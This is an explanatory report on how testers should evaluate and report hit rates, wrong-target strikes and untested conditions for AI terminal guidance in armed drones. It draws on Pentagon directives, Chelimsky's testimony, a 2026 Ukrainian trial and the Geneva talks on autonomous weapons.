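A test result also describes only the version of the software that was tested. The Department of Defense, in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, names rapid configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalise from their results. If a drone hits its target in five of ten runs, and a new version of its software then hits in nine of ten, the combined rate of 70% describes neither version. The nine hits may also overstate how well the new version would do elsewhere, because the developer had seen how the old one failed at that site.

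Freezing the software before the first run avoids both problems. The freeze should include the onboard computer, because developers may compress a model to fit smaller hardware. DoD Manual 5000.101 tells evaluators to consider how compression affects performance.

In wartime, a frozen version may be out of date by the time testers publish the result, but they still shouldn't apply that result to new software without checking. They could repeat a small standard set of runs after each update and save the held-out sites for major versions. Once a developer has studied the failures at a held-out site, testers need a new one.

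### Recorded video and simulation

Testers can't fly armed drones at vehicles in a real city, so most evidence about streets has to come from safer methods. Video recorded from a drone or a rooftop contains real buses, shadows and lookalikes, and testers can run every product on the same footage. They can also change one part of a scene, as Borne and colleagues did with artificial occlusions.

Recorded video is most useful for finding failures, because the software's steering has no effect on a recording. If a tracker regularly switches to another van on recorded video, a developer has little reason to expect it to do better in flight, but a good score is weaker evidence of how it will perform there.

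Simulation lets the software steer, and it can run thousands of combinations of conditions, including scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd beside the target. The Department of Defense recommends using the exact software from the real system where practical, and running it in a simulation the government owns so that the developer's goals don't influence the evaluation. It recommends using simulation to complement live tests and warns against relying on it too heavily.

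The main danger is that the simulated street is easy or hard for reasons that don't apply to a real one. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems explains that models trained on artificial data work in reality only if those data share the relevant patterns with real data, and that developers and operators usually don't know beforehand which patterns matter. Tests have the same problem. For example, if every simulated van has slightly different paint, a tracker may tell the vans apart more easily than it could on a real street.

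### Checking a simulation against flights

Testers can check a simulation by using it to predict the results of real flights. They choose several combinations of conditions, run the simulation for each, write down the predicted hit rates, and then fly the same combinations.

Simulated hit rates have to be compared with flight results separately for each condition. Suppose a simulation predicts hit rates of 80% in the open and 40% in traffic, and the flights produce 95% and 25%. If both conditions are equally common, the simulated and actual rates both average 60%, so the simulation looks perfect even though its prediction for traffic is 15 points too high.

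A Department of Defense guidebook advises comparing the spread of the results as well as their average. A simulated drone that always passes 2 metres from its aim point differs greatly from a real one that usually passes within half a metre but occasionally misses by 20 metres. The guidebook also suggests analysing simulated and real runs together. Testers could fit a logistic regression with a term for whether a run was real, and further terms to show whether the gap between simulation and reality grows with occlusion or traffic.

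Borne and colleagues made a narrower check of this kind by comparing their simulated processing delays with real hardware. Averaged over the methods they tested, the simulated success rates were 6.4 times closer to the hardware results than those from an existing test protocol. This is good evidence that they modelled the delays well. It doesn't show how accurately a simulation would predict a flight, because the real computer was processing recorded video and wasn't steering an aircraft.

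A simulation that matches test flights has been tested only for conditions like those of the flights. If the target was hidden for at most two seconds in those flights, the simulation's predictions for a target hidden for ten seconds are still untested.

### Flying without a warhead

Inert flights, in which the drone carries no warhead, come closest to real use. The drone approaches a chosen vehicle on a closed road, among other vehicles that carry recording equipment, and breaks off at a safe height. Testers can count how often the software switches targets while steering in real traffic, without the drone hitting anything. The vehicles should be driven remotely or the drone kept well clear of them, because even an unarmed drone can injure someone if it falls.

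The recording equipment has to be accurate enough to show which vehicle the drone was following. Ordinary satellite positioning can't reliably tell neighbouring cars in a queue apart, so testers would need more precise positioning or video clear enough to recognise each vehicle.

Breaking off early leaves out the last moments of the approach, as it did in many of the Maverick tests. A smaller number of flights into empty vehicles or padded targets can cover those moments. Staged traffic may also be tidier than a real junction, which testers can check by comparing the number of lookalikes and the length of the gaps with those from street video.

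### Is combat the best test?

Some soldiers and developers would argue that combat experience makes it unnecessary to extrapolate from test ranges. They have a point, because no test range has a real enemy, exhausted crews and streets that nobody arranged, and a large war can produce thousands of attempts. Combat also reveals uses that no test planner expected. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later worked out how to use against moving vehicles. Tests based only on the bomb's original purpose would have missed this important use.

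Attacks attempted in combat are a selected sample, and units don't see the result of every one. If units record the conditions of each attempt, analysts can correct part of the bias by reweighting, but they can't correct for conditions nobody recorded. For example, a pilot may attack in traffic only when the target is slightly apart from the other vehicles, so even an accurate hit rate for attacks in traffic would overstate how often the attacks the pilot declined would have hit.

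Units may also change where they use the guidance over time. If a new version becomes known for working in traffic, units will use it on harder streets, and its combat hit rate may fall even though the software has improved.

Combat records are least reliable on wrong hits. A unit whose video failed may never learn that its drone struck the wrong van, and it has little chance to inspect the scene in enemy territory. Testers on a range can count wrong hits because they know where every vehicle was. Measuring the wrong-target rate in combat also means that people on the street suffer the consequences of each error.

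Combat is therefore a poor substitute for controlled tests, but it is very useful for deciding what to test. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the think tank CNAS, draws a similar lesson from the spread of such technology, including the basic autonomy that guides drones in Ukraine, and calls rigorous assurance methods more critical than ever. Combat records can show what share of missions takes place in traffic, which testers can use to weight their results when calculating an overall hit rate. They can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test. If a unit reports that a drone turned towards the wrong truck as two trucks passed under a bridge, testers can stage the same crossing with inert drones, vary the length of the bridge and the distance between the trucks, and measure how often the error occurs.

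## What should a test report state, and who requires it?

Even a well-designed test helps a buyer only if the testers report enough for someone else to check the result and judge where it applies. For autonomous terminal guidance, a report should state:

- the software version, and any changes during the test
- what the person did and what the software did
- every attempt, and the stage at which it ended
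- any runs left out of the results, and why
- misses, aborts and hits on the wrong target, as separate counts
- the hit rate in each condition, with its confidence interval
- the conditions nobody tested
- who ran the test and who scored it
- how often pilots hit the target by hand in the same conditions

### The software and the pilot

A test report should give the version number so that a buyer can tell whether the product on sale is the one that passed. It should also name the onboard computer and the camera, since the same tracker can do much worse on slower hardware. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 already tells software teams to keep a similar record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A developer with a similar record of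 training data could show whether the data included the test site, though the guidance isn't a rule for weapons tests.

The report should state who found the target, who selected it, who ordered the attack and whether anyone corrected the drone's course afterwards. Calling the drone "autonomous" doesn't answer these questions because, as Just Security points out, people don't agree on what the word means for weapons. TechRadar's article on the Swedish demonstration of January 2026 says there was no human involvement in the entire process, but its headline says the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. A reader can't tell how much the map had already narrowed the search.

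Software outside the drone may also contribute to the result. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If such software pointed the pilot to the vehicle, the report should state this, because the pilot had less searching to do.

### Every attempt and every exclusion

A test report should count drones from launch and state how many reached lock-on and how many completed the approach. Readers can then calculate whichever hit rate they need. Starting the count later can hide failures elsewhere in the system. In her 1988 review of six American weapons tests, Chelimsky found pass criteria that ignored the limits of other equipment the weapon had to work with. As a result, the weapon was counted as a success in some tests even though its mission failed. A guidance module could pass in the same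 way if testers counted only flights in which the video was good enough for the pilot to lock on.

A test report should give the outcome of each excluded run, the reason for excluding it, and whether the testers decided to exclude it before or after they saw the result. Testers sometimes have a good reason to exclude a run, such as a stray car on the range, but exclusions can change the hit rate. Suppose a company launches 40 drones, excludes six runs and reports 27 hits in the other 34, a hit rate of 79%. The rate for all 40 would be 67.5% (27 of 40) if the six excluded runs all missed and 82.5% (33 of 40) if they all hit.

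Attaching the original test plan to the report lets readers see other late changes, including changes to the pass mark. In three of Chelimsky's six cases, testers did not test every requirement and critical issue as planned. In five, the plan had no clear, measurable criteria for the questions the test was meant to answer, which makes it easier to decide afterwards what counts as success.

A test report should count misses, aborts and wrong hits separately because their consequences differ so much. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines "failure" broadly enough to cover jamming, decoys, coding errors and human error. It has a separate term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. For each wrong hit, the report should record what the drone struck and whether the software had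 reported losing the original target.

### Conditions, tested and untested

A test report should state the conditions in which the testers measured each hit rate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions". It defines robustness separately, as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A single rate for a whole test mixes the two. Chelimsky found testers combining data from disparate sources into overall estimates "of unknown meaningfulness". Reporting each condition separately avoids this, and uncertainty intervals show which results come from only a few runs.

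The list of untested conditions is just as important to the people who use the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, American commanders must use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing, which they can't do unless they know what the tests left out. The report should also explain each omission. Some are unavoidable, but Chelimsky found cases in which testers had the equipment to test a weapon at the limits of its specified performance and didn't use it. For the Maverick missile, the Pentagon's operational test office told Congress that certain test equipment did not exist when it did.

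### The scorers and the comparison

A report should name the organisation that ran the test, the people who decided what counted as a hit, and the evidence they used. It should also say whether the developer's staff had any access to the crews or the data. In one of Chelimsky's cases, a contractor's employee advised the crew even though staff from the Pentagon's test office were monitoring the test on site. A developer's engineers may have to be present because they know how to repair the product, but the report should say what they did.

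A manual baseline shows how much the guidance adds. The same pilots should fly the same type of drone by hand at the same vehicle, ideally alternating manual and guided runs so that changes in the light affect both. The report should count all runs from launch and say whether the pilots had a clear radio link, since jamming alone can make guidance look far better than a pilot.

A loosely defined comparison can easily be made to favour the new weapon. Testers compared three of the six weapons Chelimsky reviewed with older systems, but sometimes left out measures on which the older system would have done better. They also excused unrealistic test conditions by assuming these affected every system equally, but in at least two cases the conditions clearly favoured the new one. One test agency reported that a weapon had shown "vast superiority" over its competitors in overall effectiveness, although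 it had done better in only two of the five mission areas compared.

### The Ukrainian announcement of September 2026

The table applies the reporting list to the announcement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine of its trial of guidance modules.

| What the announcement states | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Seven companies took part | Their names, how the organisers chose them, the software versions, and any changes between attempts |
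| Pilots took their hands off the controls, and a human makes the decision to strike | Whether the pilot or the software picked out the vehicle |
| Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six teams passed | The number of attempts and hits for each team |
| One team did not pass | How many attempts by all teams ended in a miss, an abort or a hit on something else |
| Nothing about excluded runs | Whether the organisers repeated or discarded any flights, and why |
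| The drones flew 2 km and had to acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres | The vehicle's speed and route, the light and weather, other vehicles, occlusion and jamming |
| All teams flew a single scenario | Which conditions the scenario left out |
| The ministry and Brave1 conducted the test | Who scored the hits, and from what evidence |
| Successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold this year | The number of launches, and a manual baseline from the same scenario |

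An announcement isn't a full test report, and the ministry may have given military buyers much more detail. The organisers must know how many hits each team scored, because they needed those counts to decide who passed.

A journalist could still summarise the published result accurately in one sentence:

Modules from six of seven companies hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle at least twice in up to three attempts each, but the ministry has not published the total number of hits or described the weather and surroundings.

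With a complete report, the sentence could say much more. The numbers in this example are invented:

> Version 4.2 was not changed during the test. It hit the vehicle its pilot had selected in 16 of 20 launches on an empty road in daylight (80%; 95% interval 56% to 94%) and in 9 of 20 with three similar vehicles nearby (45%; 95% interval 23% to 68%). Across both conditions, the other 15 launches ended in 8 misses, 4 aborts and 3 hits on a different vehicle. Nobody tested it at dusk, in rain or under jamming.

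That is too long for a headline. A shorter version could keep the two hit rates and the three wrong hits, because a reader who sees only "80%" will probably assume it applies in traffic.

A second sentence could give the manual baseline. Suppose pilots with a clear link hit 13 times in 20 launches on the same empty road (65%; 41% to 85%). The software did better in this sample, but the difference could easily be luck.

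### What American rules ask for

Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" checks of a weapon's hardware and software and "realistic" tests, which together should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The directive doesn't specify how many test runs are enough or what hit rate a weapon needs. Testers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive doesn't define those levels. It does assign the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the department evidently expected someone to set numbers eventually.

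The directive's testing rules would apply to a guidance module that steers towards a target chosen by a pilot, whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy it. The directive treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from a special review by senior officials, provided it has no mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets. Changes made after the initial operational test must undergo appropriate checks and tests to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, which could include a move from open country to a city. The deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review in an urgent case, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules.

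These details come from the January 2023 version of the directive, which was still the latest in March 2026 according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The requirements may have changed since then, because the White House ordered an update in June that was due by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. Under the same order, officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which could eventually include rules for reporting results. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate proposal and a sparer House version that would direct the Pentagon to update its directive, but it describes passage of the new rules as uncertain.

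The operational test office's 2010 memo comes closer to requiring numbers, since it calls for statistical confidence and power. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems adds a requirement about conditions through its rule on unfamiliar examples.

By law, the office must also report to Congress before a major weapon enters full production. The report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Officials can make these judgments without publishing a hit rate.

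Tying the report to full production creates a loophole. In the 1980s, the office told the Air Force that tests did not justify full production of LANTIRN's targeting pod, which helps aircraft attack at night. But no report was due until full production, and the office agreed to wait until the Air Force wanted more than 81 pods a year. The Air Force had already planned to buy 81 in the first year, so it kept its schedule and avoided a negative report. Cheap guidance modules might not need such a report at all, since the office mainly oversees major programmes and others that officials specifically assign to it.

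The office has also lost about half its staff since May 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut to 46 people. It can therefore observe fewer tests and check fewer reports.

### Legal reviews and the Geneva talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies much more widely than American policy. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine is a party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of weapons with autonomous functions.

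Article 36 doesn't require a hit rate, a test method or a published report, but a reviewer can hardly decide whether a weapon would be unlawful in "some" circumstances without knowing how it behaves in different ones. The reviewer would need separate wrong-target rates for an open road and a city, for example. If the test took place only on an empty range, the reviewer could approve the weapon for similar surroundings and ask for more evidence before anyone used it in traffic.

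The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to limit the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, reports that the ICRC contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path. Neither article mentions a numerical threshold.

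A drone can be predictable without having a high hit rate. If tests show that it hits 60% of the time in traffic and aborts in nearly all other cases, a commander knows roughly what to expect. A drone that hits 95% of the time on an empty range is much less predictable in traffic if nobody has tested it there. To apply the ICRC's principle, a state would therefore need test results broken down by condition and a list of the conditions nobody tested.

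In September 2026, states in Geneva agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons after three years of work. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts weapons that can't comply with the law of war. But the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. The Swiss news site Watson, in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, reported at the time that the adopted document had not been published.

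Judging from this account, the text calls for assurance that people remain in control and that weapons can be used lawfully. The deleted words "reliability" and "predictability" would have given states a reason to ask for test results, although they would not have set a hit rate either. A government can still ask for test results in a legal review, but without those words the text puts less pressure on it to do so.

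Another conference in November gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Under the consensus rule, a single country can block an agreement. Even a binding agreement might not cover most current terminal guidance, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. A module that follows a vehicle the pilot chose would probably not fit that description, although it can still switch targets and hit a vehicle nobody chose.

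### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces have a good reason to keep some results secret. An enemy could use a table of hit rates by condition to learn when a weapon is weakest and plan accordingly.

A public summary can omit that table and still be useful. It could give the number of attempts, how the pilot and software divided the work, which runs were excluded and who scored the results. These details would help an enemy very little, but they would let readers judge how much a published hit rate proves. Results for each condition could go in a restricted annex for buyers, commanders and legal reviewers. It is harder to decide whether to publish the list of untested conditions, because it might suggest countermeasures to an enemy. If officials restrict the list, an independent reviewer could at least state publicly whether the test covered the conditions in which the armed forces plan to use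 the weapon.

Chelimsky's testimony shows that such a division can work. She publicly told Congress how many of the six tests had each kind of problem and gave general examples, such as missing countermeasures and slow targets. The details stayed in a classified report, and she offered to take questions that required classified answers in a closed session. She also said she knew of no reason officials could not report a test's limitations completely and accurately.

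But a summary can mislead if its writer is too generous, as the Pentagon's test office was in most of Chelimsky's cases, or sees only part of the evidence. Chelimsky's team did not receive all the documents it requested. Whoever writes the public summary should have the complete flight records and no stake in the sale, and a parliamentary committee or audit office should be able to check the restricted annex.

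Delay is a more serious objection in wartime, because soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon that works. In a memo he signed in September 2026, Hegseth told US commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo covers only counter-drone systems, and that lawyers should complete their weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

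Faster approval can also mean weaker evidence. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about rapidly updating Directive 3000.09 and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. He wrote a week after the White House ordered the update, so his letter doesn't show what the Pentagon changed.

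Most items on the reporting list would take little time to complete. Flying more runs in more conditions takes much longer, but testers can report a quick test honestly without extra flights if they state which conditions they left out.

Good records can speed up procurement. In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat, and to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. To judge whether an old result applies, officials need a report that gives the product's configuration and the test conditions. A defence ministry could use the same approach for guidance modules. If a module passed on open ground, the ministry could approve it for that setting immediately and extend the approval to towns only after testing it among other vehicles.
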